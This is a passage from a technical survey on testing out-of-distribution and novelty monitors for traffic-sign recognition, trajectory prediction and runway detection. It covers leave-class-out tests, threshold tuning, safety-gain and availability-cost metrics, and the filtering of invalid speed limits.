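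*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents DC-MMD, a monitor that checks how well a car predicts the paths of other vehicles. Prediction errors alternate between a low level in routine traffic and a high level in complex situations, so a simple threshold would trigger at every busy junction. DC-MMD pairs each error with the one before it, groups the pairs into blocks of 50 time steps, and measures how far each block's distribution of pairs is from that of the training data. It then keeps a cumulative sum of these distances.

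Guo and Su guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least $m\,e^{qb}$, where $m$ is the block length, $q$ is a positive constant and $b$ is the alarm limit. Their bound on the average detection delay grows only in proportion to $b$. Raising the limit by a fixed amount therefore multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by a constant factor but adds only a fixed amount to the delay bound. In tests on three driving datasets, DC-MMD reduced the delay by 15–35% compared with earlier sequential methods at similar false-alarm rates. Its AUROC was 0.93 on highways and 0.84 in dense city traffic, compared with 0.88 and 0.77 for the best earlier method.

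Unlike a conformal threshold, this monitor has a guarantee about detection, but the guarantee holds only if the offset $\zeta$ is smaller than the distance between the new conditions and the old ones, which is unknown in advance. The constant $q$ also has to be estimated before the formula gives a number of hours. Guo and Su made the novel test scenes by shifting recorded paths by half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction error. The main limitation is that the monitor needs the true outcome. A car can measure where the vehicle ahead went a few seconds later, but it never receives the correct label for a sign. An alarm for signs would have to accumulate novelty scores instead, and a new sign with ordinary scores would add nothing to the total.

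### When known signs start to look different

A threshold set using clear-day data can fail in fog even when all the signs are familiar. Experiments on object detectors show the size of the effect, because a detector discards known objects when its confidence in them is too low, much as a confidence alarm rejects known signs. Taylor and colleagues set a detector's threshold to lose at most 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector lost 25.1% in fog, and with a threshold set using clear-day data, it lost 28–36% at night.

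Separate thresholds for each condition brought the losses back within 20%, but at night they let through 43 to 117 false detections per image. A sign alarm with a more lenient threshold for fog would instead let more new signs pass as known. The car must also recognize which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

Chow's rule has the same weakness because calibration also depends on the conditions. Hekler and colleagues found that, on severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling fitted on clean images left one network, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without scaling.

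Conformal guarantees no longer hold once the data stop being exchangeable, which can happen even on streams that look normal. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a monitor that accumulates conformal p-values over time and should have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. They ran it on real forecasting data, such as electricity use and road traffic, without adding faults. About 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm under the guarantee, but all 135 did. Because the real data may have contained some genuine drift, they also ran the full system on artificial data without drift, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. The same monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs when given independent artificial scores. Successive video frames also depend on one another, so a sign alarm that accumulates p-values needs the same test on ordinary drives before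 anyone relies on its stated false-alarm rate.

Such failures are easier to notice because novel signs are rare. If only one sign in 10,000 is novel, nearly all alarms are false, so the overall alarm rate is almost equal to the false-alarm rate. An engineer can therefore monitor the false-alarm rate without labelling any images. A rise from 10 alarms an hour to 40 means that known signs have begun to look different or that many new ones have appeared at once.

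The alarm rate cannot show which of the two has happened. Balachandran proved that no method without labels can separate a change in the known inputs from novel inputs that look like the most unusual known ones. Keeping false alarms within $\alpha$ under the first possibility limits the detection rate under the second to

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With $\alpha$ = 5% and one novel sign in 10,000, the limit is 99.8% and hardly matters. If a country replaces its signs and half of those on the road become novel, the limit falls to 9.5%. Software that raises its threshold whenever alarms become frequent would then suppress most of the alarms on the new signs.

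## Testing the alarm before relying on it

To measure the detection rate, an engineer needs novel signs, and can create some by withholding a known sign from training. Suppose the classifier knows 50 signs, including the 60 speed limit sign. The engineer sets aside every picture of that sign, retrains the classifier on the other 49, recomputes the class means and the threshold, and then tests the system on the pictures set aside. These pictures now belong to a novel class, but they come from the same cameras and roads as the known signs.

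Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, recommend this leave-class-out test as the default for object recognition. They advise repeating it with different novel classes, because a single choice may favour one detector by chance. The result describes the training method more than the classifier used in the car, which has been trained on all 50 signs.

The class held out as novel must be removed from every step, including training the network and fitting the detector. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, for a detector on scanned documents. The supposedly novel class, office memos, was still in the data used for both steps, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC was 0.911. The same mistake had given the Mahalanobis distance an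 AUROC of 0.555, which could have been taken for a valid result on a hard class, but the corrected value was 0.937.

Balachandran also proposes a check that doesn't require retraining the network. The tester fits a simple linear classifier, using labels, to separate the supposedly novel class from the known ones. A class the network was trained on is nearly always separable this way. If the separation is almost perfect but no real detector reaches an AUROC of 0.65, the class has probably leaked into the training data. In experiments with deliberate leaks, the check found 18 of 20 and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

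### Choosing the novel signs

If the engineer has time for only a few retraining runs, they should leave out signs that the specification lists as dangerous to confuse, such as speed limits and the give-way sign. For each omitted class, they should record which labels the classifier gave to the images the alarm missed. Some tests should leave out a whole family of signs, because a new sign may not closely resemble any known sign.

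Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that the choice of novel images can matter more than the choice of detector. Some of the usual test sets were trivial, and others contained images that were practically undetectable. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) gives an example using ReAct, a method that clips unusually large feature values. On a MobileNet-V2 trained on ImageNet, ReAct's AUROC was about 0.93 for textures but only 0.62 for SSB-hard, a near-novelty set.

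Testing an alarm on unrelated image sets makes novelty detection look easy. Ahmed and Courville note that simple image statistics can distinguish photographs of objects from house numbers or indoor scenes, and they found that trivial detectors did reasonably well on the usual tests. A traffic-sign alarm that only measured the amount of red in the picture might do well against photographs of bedrooms but would be useless for detecting a sign with a new speed limit.

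Errors in a test set can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran cites an earlier check of novelty sets used with ImageNet, in which more than half the images in some sets showed objects from known classes. Someone has to check the test images before counting every one that doesn't set off the alarm as a miss.

### Keeping the test separate

A car's camera may record 30 frames of one sign as it approaches. If the engineer splits the frames at random, some go into training and others into the test. The sign then looks more familiar in the test than a sign on a new road would, so the measured false-alarm rate is too low. All frames of a physical sign therefore belong on one side of the split. Keeping whole drives together is safer still, because signs seen on the same drive share the light and the dirt on the windscreen.

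The threshold must also be fixed before the test begins. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticize the common practice of setting a separate threshold for each novel dataset, which is impossible in a real system. They tested ODIN with CIFAR-10 as the known data and a single threshold that gave 5% false alarms. ODIN missed 4.3% of TinyImageNet photographs, 11.4% of scenes and 50.9% of house numbers. Yet its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.899, which many researchers would call good.

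An example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose half of the novel signs score higher than every known sign, and the other half score higher than only 80% of known signs. The AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm catches only the first half. Catching the rest would require a false-alarm rate of 20%. The AUROC is still high because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including those nobody would accept.

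The deleted 60 limit cannot be used both to tune the threshold and to test it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tuned the thresholds of 24 monitors with and without examples of the threat used in testing. The threats included novel classes, changed conditions and deliberate manipulation. Thresholds worked best when they were tuned with examples of the same threat, and Dang and colleagues doubt that earlier results obtained this way represent real use. Adding a mixture of other threats to the tuning data did not make up for missing examples of the tested threat. When the threat is unknown, they recommend tuning on familiar data alone.

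The test also needs images of known signs in fog, at night, under partial snow cover and through a different camera. The tester records whether the classifier labelled each image correctly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note that a car may need to respond differently to a blurred sign and a new one, so the tester should report results for the two separately. Good results on still photographs need to be confirmed on video, where performance can be worse.

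### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A detection rate does not show how much safer the car becomes or how often it stops for nothing. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Let $S$ be a score for how safely the system behaves after an input and $M$ a score for how well it carries out its task. The subscript $f$ means the classifier alone, $f,m$ the classifier with its monitor, and $*$ a perfect classifier. Over $n$ test inputs,

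$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(S_{f,m}(x_i) - S_f(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(S_{*}(x_i) - S_{f,m}(x_i)\big)$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(M_f(x_i) - M_{f,m}(x_i)\big)$$

The simplest version counts each wrong label that the system uses as one hazard and each correct label that it discards as one loss. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs with a wrong label and an alarm, residual hazard is the share with a wrong label and no alarm, and availability cost is the share with a correct label and an alarm. If a classifier misreads 20 of 1,000 signs, and the alarm fires for 12 of those and for 49 correctly read signs, the safety gain is 0.012, the residual hazard is 0.008 and the availability cost is 0.049. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the classifier's error rate, which is 0.02 here.

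The simple version treats all errors as equally bad. Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a 30 speed limit as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit, and the general formulas can account for this difference through $S$.

Scoring images one at a time can also make a monitor look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, and ran the scene 53 times with various image faults. Scored by image, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. When they scored the same system by what happened to the car, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and the availability cost rose to 0.80. Each alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so an early false alarm prevented all the driving that would have followed.

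Safety gain can be negative. In another example, a drone must choose an emergency landing zone, and a monitor that rejects a good zone may leave only worse ones. A monitor could also make a car less safe if the car brakes hard on a motorway after every alarm. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. This can reveal such effects before a road test.

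### Three monitors on a runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues used the simple version of these measures to test their three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They first specified the operational design domain, including a cone of permitted approach positions from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with limits on the aircraft's angles. They kept the 7,868 (64%) of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the public dataset LARD that met these limits. They then split these images by runway, using 6,410 of 22 runways for training and 1,458 of five others for validation. The network was a small version of YOLOv5, which draws boxes around objects.

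The monitors ran in series:

- The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the cone.
- The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor compared the network's logits with the ranges it had recorded for correct detections in training.

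The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough. Without a monitor, 20.2% of the images were errors. The last column of the table shows the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random, and is not an experimental result.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
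|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Domain and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Domain and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| Input and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

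Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement one another, since their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Together they stopped almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly, and the error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Much of the safety gain came simply from rejecting many images. Only the model-scope monitor clearly beat random rejection, with almost twice the gain. In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues had tested three monitors on 79 datasets, some with novel classes, and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

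In a second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted all 2,212 images with five effects at three strengths each, giving 15 settings. This test did not involve the operating-domain monitor, because the corruptions left the recorded position and angles unchanged. The table shows six of the settings.

| Corruption (strength) | Errors without monitor | Input monitor, gain / cost | Model-scope monitor, gain / cost |
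|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (3) | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.098 |
| Defocus blur (2) | 0.421 | 0.421 / 0.579 | 0.094 / 0.116 |
| Fog (1) | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.076 |
| Frosted blur (2) | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.108 |
| Gaussian noise (1) | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise (3) | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.085 |

The input monitor stopped every error in several settings, but only by rejecting all or nearly all images. It rejected at least 98% of the images in seven of the 15 settings. That is reasonable under strong noise, where the network was wrong 82% of the time, but under weak noise it discards mostly correct classifications, because the network was right 68% of the time. The monitor did not respond to medium-strength frosted blur, which nearly doubled the network's errors. It rejected 19% of those images, the same share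 as without any corruption, evidently because the blur left the four image statistics within their usual ranges.

The model-scope monitor caught between 6% and 34% of the errors, depending on the setting, and did worst under strong noise, so it makes sense to run the input monitor first. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use. Their experiment also provides little evidence about novel classes, because every image contained a runway. It is more useful for designing a test of a sign alarm than for predicting the result.

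### Novelty as a proxy for error

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should stop wrong outputs, and that novelty detection is only a proxy for this. In their simulation, even a perfect novelty detector missed errors on known classes. Testers have the correct labels, so they can measure how many errors a monitor stops rather than how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. The choice of measure also changed the ranking of real monitors. Among the six compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors but was not the most sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

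Flagging unfamiliar inputs and flagging errors are the same goal for a strictly novel class, because every label the classifier can give is wrong. The two goals conflict when the system responds correctly to an unfamiliar input. A classifier may read a known sign correctly in fog that was absent from its training data. It may also label a new "school zone 30" sign as an ordinary 30 limit, and the car still drives at the correct speed. If the tester counts only harmful errors, an alarm in either case is a nuisance.

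The car was lucky, and a safety case cannot rely on luck. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues explain that its claims apply only within the operational design domain, with no guarantee outside it. Tests on ordinary 30 signs provide no evidence about school-zone signs, and the classifier might give the next new sign a dangerous label. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) formally requires that everything the detector accepts lie within the domain that people have specified.

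The reply is convincing for new signs but weaker for fog. An engineer can photograph known signs in fog, measure the classifier's accuracy and add fog to the stated domain. Correct labels in fog are then no longer luck, and rejecting them loses useful output. A sensible test therefore counts errors inside the domain and treats every accepted input from outside it as a failure. In the runway result, the operating-domain monitor's availability cost of 0.159 came from images outside the landing cone that the network happened to get right. Leaving those images out of the count lowers the combined availability cost of all three monitors from 0.311 to 0.152.

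Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use a measure that combines both kinds of failure:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted known inputs with a wrong label} + \text{accepted novel inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}$$

They also let the system use two scores with separate thresholds, one for novelty and one for errors, and accept an input only if it passes both. Adding a novelty score to softmax confidence helped with far novelty but only a little with near novelty. The extra score may therefore help little with a new speed limit, just as internal features added little in the audit of driving monitors.

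### How many novel examples are enough

If the alarm misses a share $p$ of novel signs, the probability that it catches $n$ independent ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 300, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. An alarm with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore catch all 300 less than 5% of the time, so a test with no misses supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, catching all $n$ signs supports a miss rate below about $3/n$ at the same confidence. One miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

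The examples must be independent. Three hundred frames that show only ten physical signs may contain little more information than ten examples, and ten examples without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%. If the claim is about new designs, not just new photographs of one design, the tester must count designs. A classifier with 50 classes has only 50 designs to leave out. Even if the alarm caught all of them, the test would support only a miss rate below about 6%.

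At the earlier rate of one novel sign every 50 hours, collecting the 300 examples on the road would take 15,000 hours of driving. Leave-class-out tests and invented signs are much faster, but the limit then applies only to novelties like those in the test. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues more broadly that novelty detectors cannot remove the difficulty of proving very low error rates from samples of images, because the detectors themselves can be evaluated only on such samples.

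### Standards and the safety case

ISO 21448, the full standard that replaced ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022, calls on carmakers to look for hazardous situations they did not foresee and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence. That evidence could include the alarm's detection rate, along with the conditions and signs used to measure it.

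European aviation guidance is closer to the tests described here. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA applies the concept of an operational design domain to machine-learning components and recommends that training data represent a domain specified beforehand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* lists EASA monitoring targets, of which a confidence-based alarm covers only the output.

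Developers may be unable to justify a general detection rate for a novelty detector in a safety case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that they can measure a detector's false-alarm rate and compare detectors on particular datasets, but cannot establish an absolute detection rate because they have no representative sample of everything outside the intended use. They can justify a figure for simpler checks. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope uses occur because the vehicle has left Germany, and a position check detects 99% of those. Even if nothing else works, the system detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of out-of-scope uses. Developers can support that figure with data on where the cars go and how reliable the position check is.

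## Traffic signs and vehicle signals

In a moving car, one program selects which parts of the camera image reach the classifier, and another determines how the classifier's labels are used. Either program can cause a novelty detector that worked well on individual photographs to fail. Edge-TSR, the sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks*, is a good example because its developers ran it on a small dashboard computer and filmed signs it had not been trained to recognize.

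### From the camera frame to the label

Edge-TSR processes a sign in five steps:

1. In every third video frame, a detector looks for anything that resembles a traffic sign, without deciding which sign it is. It ignores boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high.
2. A tracker works out which boxes in successive frames show the same physical sign.
3. The software adds a margin of 20% on each side of the box, cuts out that part of the frame and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels.
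4. A ResNet-50 trained on 41 classes of Indian traffic sign gives this crop a label and a softmax confidence.
5. A final stage compares the sign's five most recent labels and decides which one to output.

A novelty score belongs at the fourth step, where the logits and features are available.

Edge-TSR's detector handles unfamiliar signs better than its classifier because the detector only has to recognize that something is a sign. In dense night traffic, Edge-TSR had a detection score of 73.1% (mAP@50, which rewards finding signs and penalizes false boxes) and labelled 75.3% of signs correctly. On the video of unfamiliar signs, the detection score fell to 59.4% and label accuracy fell to 37.1%.

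The video mixes new kinds of sign with known kinds in unusual shapes, materials or lettering. The developers report a single accuracy of 37.1% for both, so the figure doesn't measure how well the system handles novelty. More training pictures could help only with the unusual versions of known signs.

Ordinary signs are also harder on video than in photographs. The developers ran three earlier sign readers on both:

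| Sign reader | Detection score, photographs / video | Label accuracy, photographs / video |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0% / 60.5% | 83.9% / 63.0% |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8% / 70.5% | 89.7% / 72.9% |
| LENS-Net | 94.5% / 65.7% | 88.4% / 68.6% |

The detection scores fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. The photographs came from the same recordings as the video, but the people who selected them had left out frames with severe glare or motion blur. Known signs in such frames tend to look unfamiliar, so a threshold set on the photographs would probably raise too many alarms in the car.

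### Locked labels and confident errors

Edge-TSR's last step steadies the labels by locking one once it appears in at least three of the last five classifications with an average confidence above 60%. The system then outputs the locked label in every later frame, unless another label also appears three times with an average confidence more than 5 points higher. "Unknown" results in between have no effect.

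For known signs, the complete stabilizer raised label accuracy in dense traffic from 64.8% to 75.3% and took 0.07 milliseconds per classified frame. The label changed between 2.23% of consecutive observations without locking and 0.69% with it.

The same mechanism can preserve an early mistake about a new sign. Suppose the classifier has no label for a 60 limit and, from far away, labels one "limit 80" three times with 70% confidence, which locks the label. As the car gets closer and the digits become sharper, the classifier switches to "unknown", but the system continues to report "limit 80" because only another known label with more than 75% confidence could replace it, and no known label is correct. An alarm should therefore read the classifier's scores before the locking step, and it needs to be able to cancel a locked label.

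Edge-TSR has two rules against doubtful labels. One is the 60% condition for locking, and the other changes "advertisement" to "unknown" if the box is less than 50 pixels wide or high. These rules help with some unfamiliar objects, such as two direction boards in an unfamiliar style that were labelled "direction" at only 52% and 50%, too low to lock. But the classifier also gave that label to a large decorative blue board with white text, at 89% confidence. Neither rule can stop a confident error on a large object, and repeated observations would lock in the wrong label.

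The decorative board is not a traffic sign, so this example is strictly a false detection. However, the developers name confident misclassification of unseen signs as the main failure on this video. They recommend adding an energy score or a distance from class prototypes but tested neither.

A sign usually stays in view long enough for the system to combine several scores. At 71 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres between classified frames, and a sign visible for two or three seconds is classified 10 to 15 times. Signs at motorway exits may disappear sooner, and the developers saw a few cases at high speed where the system had too few observations to lock a label.

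### Signs withheld from training

In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) ran an early test with real traffic signs as the novel classes. They divided the sign classes in Tsinghua-Tencent 100K, a collection of Chinese street-view images, into three groups. Half were known classes, 20% were available as outliers during training, and 30% appeared only in the test.

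Instead of training the network to produce softmax shares, they used metric learning, which groups images by class. For two images at distance $D$ from each other, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-y)\,D^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,\max(0,\,m-D)^2$$

where $y$ is 0 for images of the same class and 1 for different classes, and $m$ is the distance the engineer wants between classes. With $m = 10$, two different signs at a distance of 4 add 18 to the loss, and at a distance of 12 they add nothing. The known classes form clusters, and an image far from all of them counts as novel. Outliers can join the training as images that must keep their distance from every known class, without having to form a cluster of their own.

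Masana and colleagues compared this with ODIN, the adjusted softmax confidence. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better.

| Method | Novel signs, look-alikes kept together | Novel signs, random splits | Background patches, look-alikes kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 8.7% | 20.9% | 22.4% |
| Metric learning | 5.2% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
| With other novel signs as outliers | 4.4% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
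| With background patches as outliers | 8.7% | 20.4% | 0.01% |

The first column looks excellent, but Masana and colleagues divided the classes in a way that made the task easier. They kept very similar signs in the same group, such as all speed limits or all turning arrows, reasoning that a developer would rarely teach a classifier only some of them. The test therefore did not measure whether a network trained on the 50 and 80 limits can detect a 60 sign as new.

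The random splits allowed novel signs to closely resemble known ones, for example a novel right-turn sign and a known left-turn sign. The miss rate rose to about 21%, and metric learning lost its advantage over ODIN. The miss rate for the look-alikes alone may be much higher. If they made up a quarter of the novel signs, and the rest were still missed 5.2% of the time, about 69% of the look-alikes would have to be missed to produce that average.

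Using other novel signs as outliers helped in both kinds of split. This is the most encouraging result in the table for a sign alarm, since foreign or invented signs could also serve as outliers. Background patches were a poor substitute. A network trained on them rejected background almost perfectly, but on the grouped split it missed more novel signs than metric learning without outliers.

Rejecting background is still useful in a car, because the detector sometimes boxes things that are not signs. In rain, Edge-TSR's detector boxed a brake light that water on the lens had spread into a red disc. On the grouped split, metric learning accepted far fewer background patches than ODIN without losing accuracy on known signs (98.9% against 98.3%). An engineer should check accuracy again before using metric learning for another task, because on the small object photographs of CIFAR-10, Masana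 and colleagues' network labelled only 54.0% correctly, compared with about 80% for ordinary training.

### Placing a new sign under its type

A detector that labels a sign only as "unknown" doesn't distinguish a new no-entry sign from a new museum sign. Identifying the sign's general category would help the system choose a response. If the sign is a prohibition, it may forbid the car's next manoeuvre. If it is a speed limit, the previous limit may have ended, even though the system can't read the new one. If it is only tourist information, the car can continue without alerting the driver.

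Ruiz and Serrat (2022), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Traffic Sign Recognition*, trained a network to give this kind of answer. They arranged the known signs in a tree, so that "limit 20" sits under "speed limit", which sits under "prohibition". Each sign class and parent type has a prototype, a list of numbers that represents its typical features. Each training pass relabels a different random share of the sign images with their parent types, so that the parent types also have examples.

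The system computes the cosine similarity between a new image's features and every prototype. It then adds a fixed offset to the similarities of the parent types and picks the highest value. If that value belongs to a single sign class, the system treats the sign as known, and if it belongs to a parent type, the system reports a new sign of that type.

Suppose a 60 limit sign, which is new to the system, has a similarity of 0.82 to "limit 80" and 0.79 to "speed limit". An offset of 0.02 raises the "speed limit" score to 0.81, so the system reports "limit 80". An offset of 0.05 raises it to 0.84, so the system reports a new speed limit. A larger offset catches more new signs but also mislabels more known signs as new.

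Ruiz and Serrat tested the method on Tsinghua-Tencent 100K and on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which has photographs from around the world. They treated the 20% of classes with the fewest images as novel, after removing the very rarest classes from the Tsinghua data.

| | Tsinghua-Tencent | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|
| Known sign classes | 80 | 164 |
| Parent types | 14 | 40 |
| Novel sign classes | 23 | 39 |
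| Novel signs placed under the correct parent, at 80% accuracy on known signs | 81% | 36% |
| The same, at 90% accuracy on known signs | 75% | 24% |

#### Why the results differ so much

The Mapillary tree has almost three times as many parent types as the Tsinghua tree, so there are more ways to choose the wrong one. Its signs are also much more varied. The Tsinghua collection contains only standard round and triangular signs, whereas Mapillary also includes direction, information and motorway signs from many countries and cameras.

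Ruiz and Serrat's class definitions may also have contributed. They grouped signs by meaning, and in one case merged five differently drawn chevron signs into one class, so a single prototype has to represent several designs. The method relies on signs with related meanings looking alike, which is more often true within one country's system of shapes and colours than across the world.

These explanations are plausible, but no experiment varied one factor at a time. Two older methods in the same comparison also did worse on Mapillary, which suggests that its data are harder in general. At 70% accuracy on known signs, the better of the two placed 49% of novel signs correctly on Tsinghua and 25% on Mapillary, compared with 84% and 41% for the new method.

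The network also had to learn features from traffic signs first. With features learned only from ImageNet's everyday photographs, the share placed correctly at 80% accuracy on known signs fell from 81% to 27% on Tsinghua and was zero on Mapillary.

The Tsinghua result is probably the better guide for an alarm used in one country, but a carmaker that wants one classifier for many markets faces conditions closer to those in Mapillary.

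#### What the percentages leave out

The detection rate is at least 36%, and possibly much higher, because the 36% excludes cases where the system detects that a sign is new but assigns it to the wrong category, such as reporting a new prohibition as a new warning sign.

Ruiz and Serrat also measure how far each answer is from the correct place in the tree. The average distance was about one step on Mapillary and about a fifth of a step on Tsinghua. However, two answers at the same distance can differ greatly in how much they matter for safety. If the correct answer for a new 60 limit sign is "speed limit", then "prohibition" and "limit 80" are both one step away, but "prohibition" is cautious and slightly too vague, while "limit 80" is the kind of mistake novelty detection is meant to prevent. Testers should therefore count separately how many new signs receive the name of a known one.

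Accuracy on known signs matters just as much in daily use. At 90% accuracy, a car that passes 200 familiar signs in an hour would get 20 wrong, either by misreading them or by reporting them as new. At 80%, it would get 40 wrong. A carmaker would have to improve these figures considerably before showing the results to drivers, but the same output could already help someone sort recorded images of new signs.

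### Rules about shape and colour

Road authorities publish exactly what each sign looks like, so a program can check the classifier's label against that description. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) does this for 43 classes of German traffic sign. It trains separate networks to recognize a sign's class, shape and colour. A typical rule is that a stop sign must be a red octagon. If the class network predicts a stop sign and the shape network predicts a triangle, at least one of them is wrong or the sign is unusual.

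Each rule has a weight $w_i$, which the method learns from known signs. The novelty score adds up the weights of the rules that the image satisfies and reverses the sign:

$$s(x) = -\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

Here $\varphi_i(x)$ is 1 if the image satisfies rule $i$ and 0 otherwise. Breaking the stop-sign rule raises the score by about 4.89. An engineer investigating an alarm can see which rule caused it, whereas a high Mahalanobis distance comes with no such explanation.

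The rules were a weak detector on their own, with an AUROC of 0.86 but an FPR95 of 94%. They worked better when added to other scores, lowering FPR95 from 0.86% to 0.54% for an ensemble and from 1.85% to 1.20% for the Mahalanobis distance. A stricter version from earlier work, which rejects an image that breaks any rule, did about as well with the ensemble (0.48%), so the learned weights had no clear benefit for signs.

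These near-perfect figures are weak evidence of how well the method detects new signs, because the novel test images were scenes, animals, plants, everyday objects and random noise. A new 60 limit sign has the same round shape and red border as the 80 limit sign, so it satisfies every rule for the label "limit 80". The rules could detect a blue stop sign, or a new triangular sign that the class network mistakes for a round one.

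An engineer could extend the idea to digits by adding a separate network that reads numbers. The system would raise an alarm if the two networks disagreed, for example if the number reader output "60" for a sign that the classifier labels "limit 80". This could work for a limit that was missing from the classifier's training data, provided that the number reader was trained on all ten digits from other signs.

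Such checks work only if the networks make their mistakes independently. Kirchheim and Ortmeier also tried a smaller design in which the three networks shared every layer except the last. The AUROC of the rules alone fell from 0.86 to 0.54, and adding the rules to the ensemble slightly worsened its FPR95, from 3.3% to 3.7%. A car computer with room for only one shared network would lose most of the benefit.

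### Speed limits that do not exist

Some wrong labels can be ruled out without examining the image. In 2026, the British vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research drove three cars on public roads and recorded the speed limits displayed by their intelligent speed assist, a system that has been mandatory in new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024.

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* names the cars and reports that the testers drove just over 4,500 miles in more than three weeks. European approval requires the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance driven. Thatcham also counted how often the display was right when the limit changed, allowing it up to two seconds to respond, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

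| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars pass the distance test, even though the MG showed the wrong limit at about one change in four. Long stretches without a new sign raise the distance figure, because a car that already shows the right limit only has to keep showing it. If a car misses a change but corrects its display at a sign a mile later, it is wrong for only one mile out of hundreds. The count at limit changes is the better measure for new signs, because they also matter at the moment the car passes them.

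All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in UK law. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) lists repeated displays of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control follows such a value, the car may brake or accelerate hard for no reason. Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, recommends filtering out values that are not valid in the market where the car is driving.

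Such a filter needs no novelty score. For Britain, the list might contain 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph, and the software would not display or act on any other value. It would reject a reading of 100 mph even if the classifier gave it 99.9% confidence. The filter takes almost no computation, and an engineer can check it completely by trying every value the system can output.

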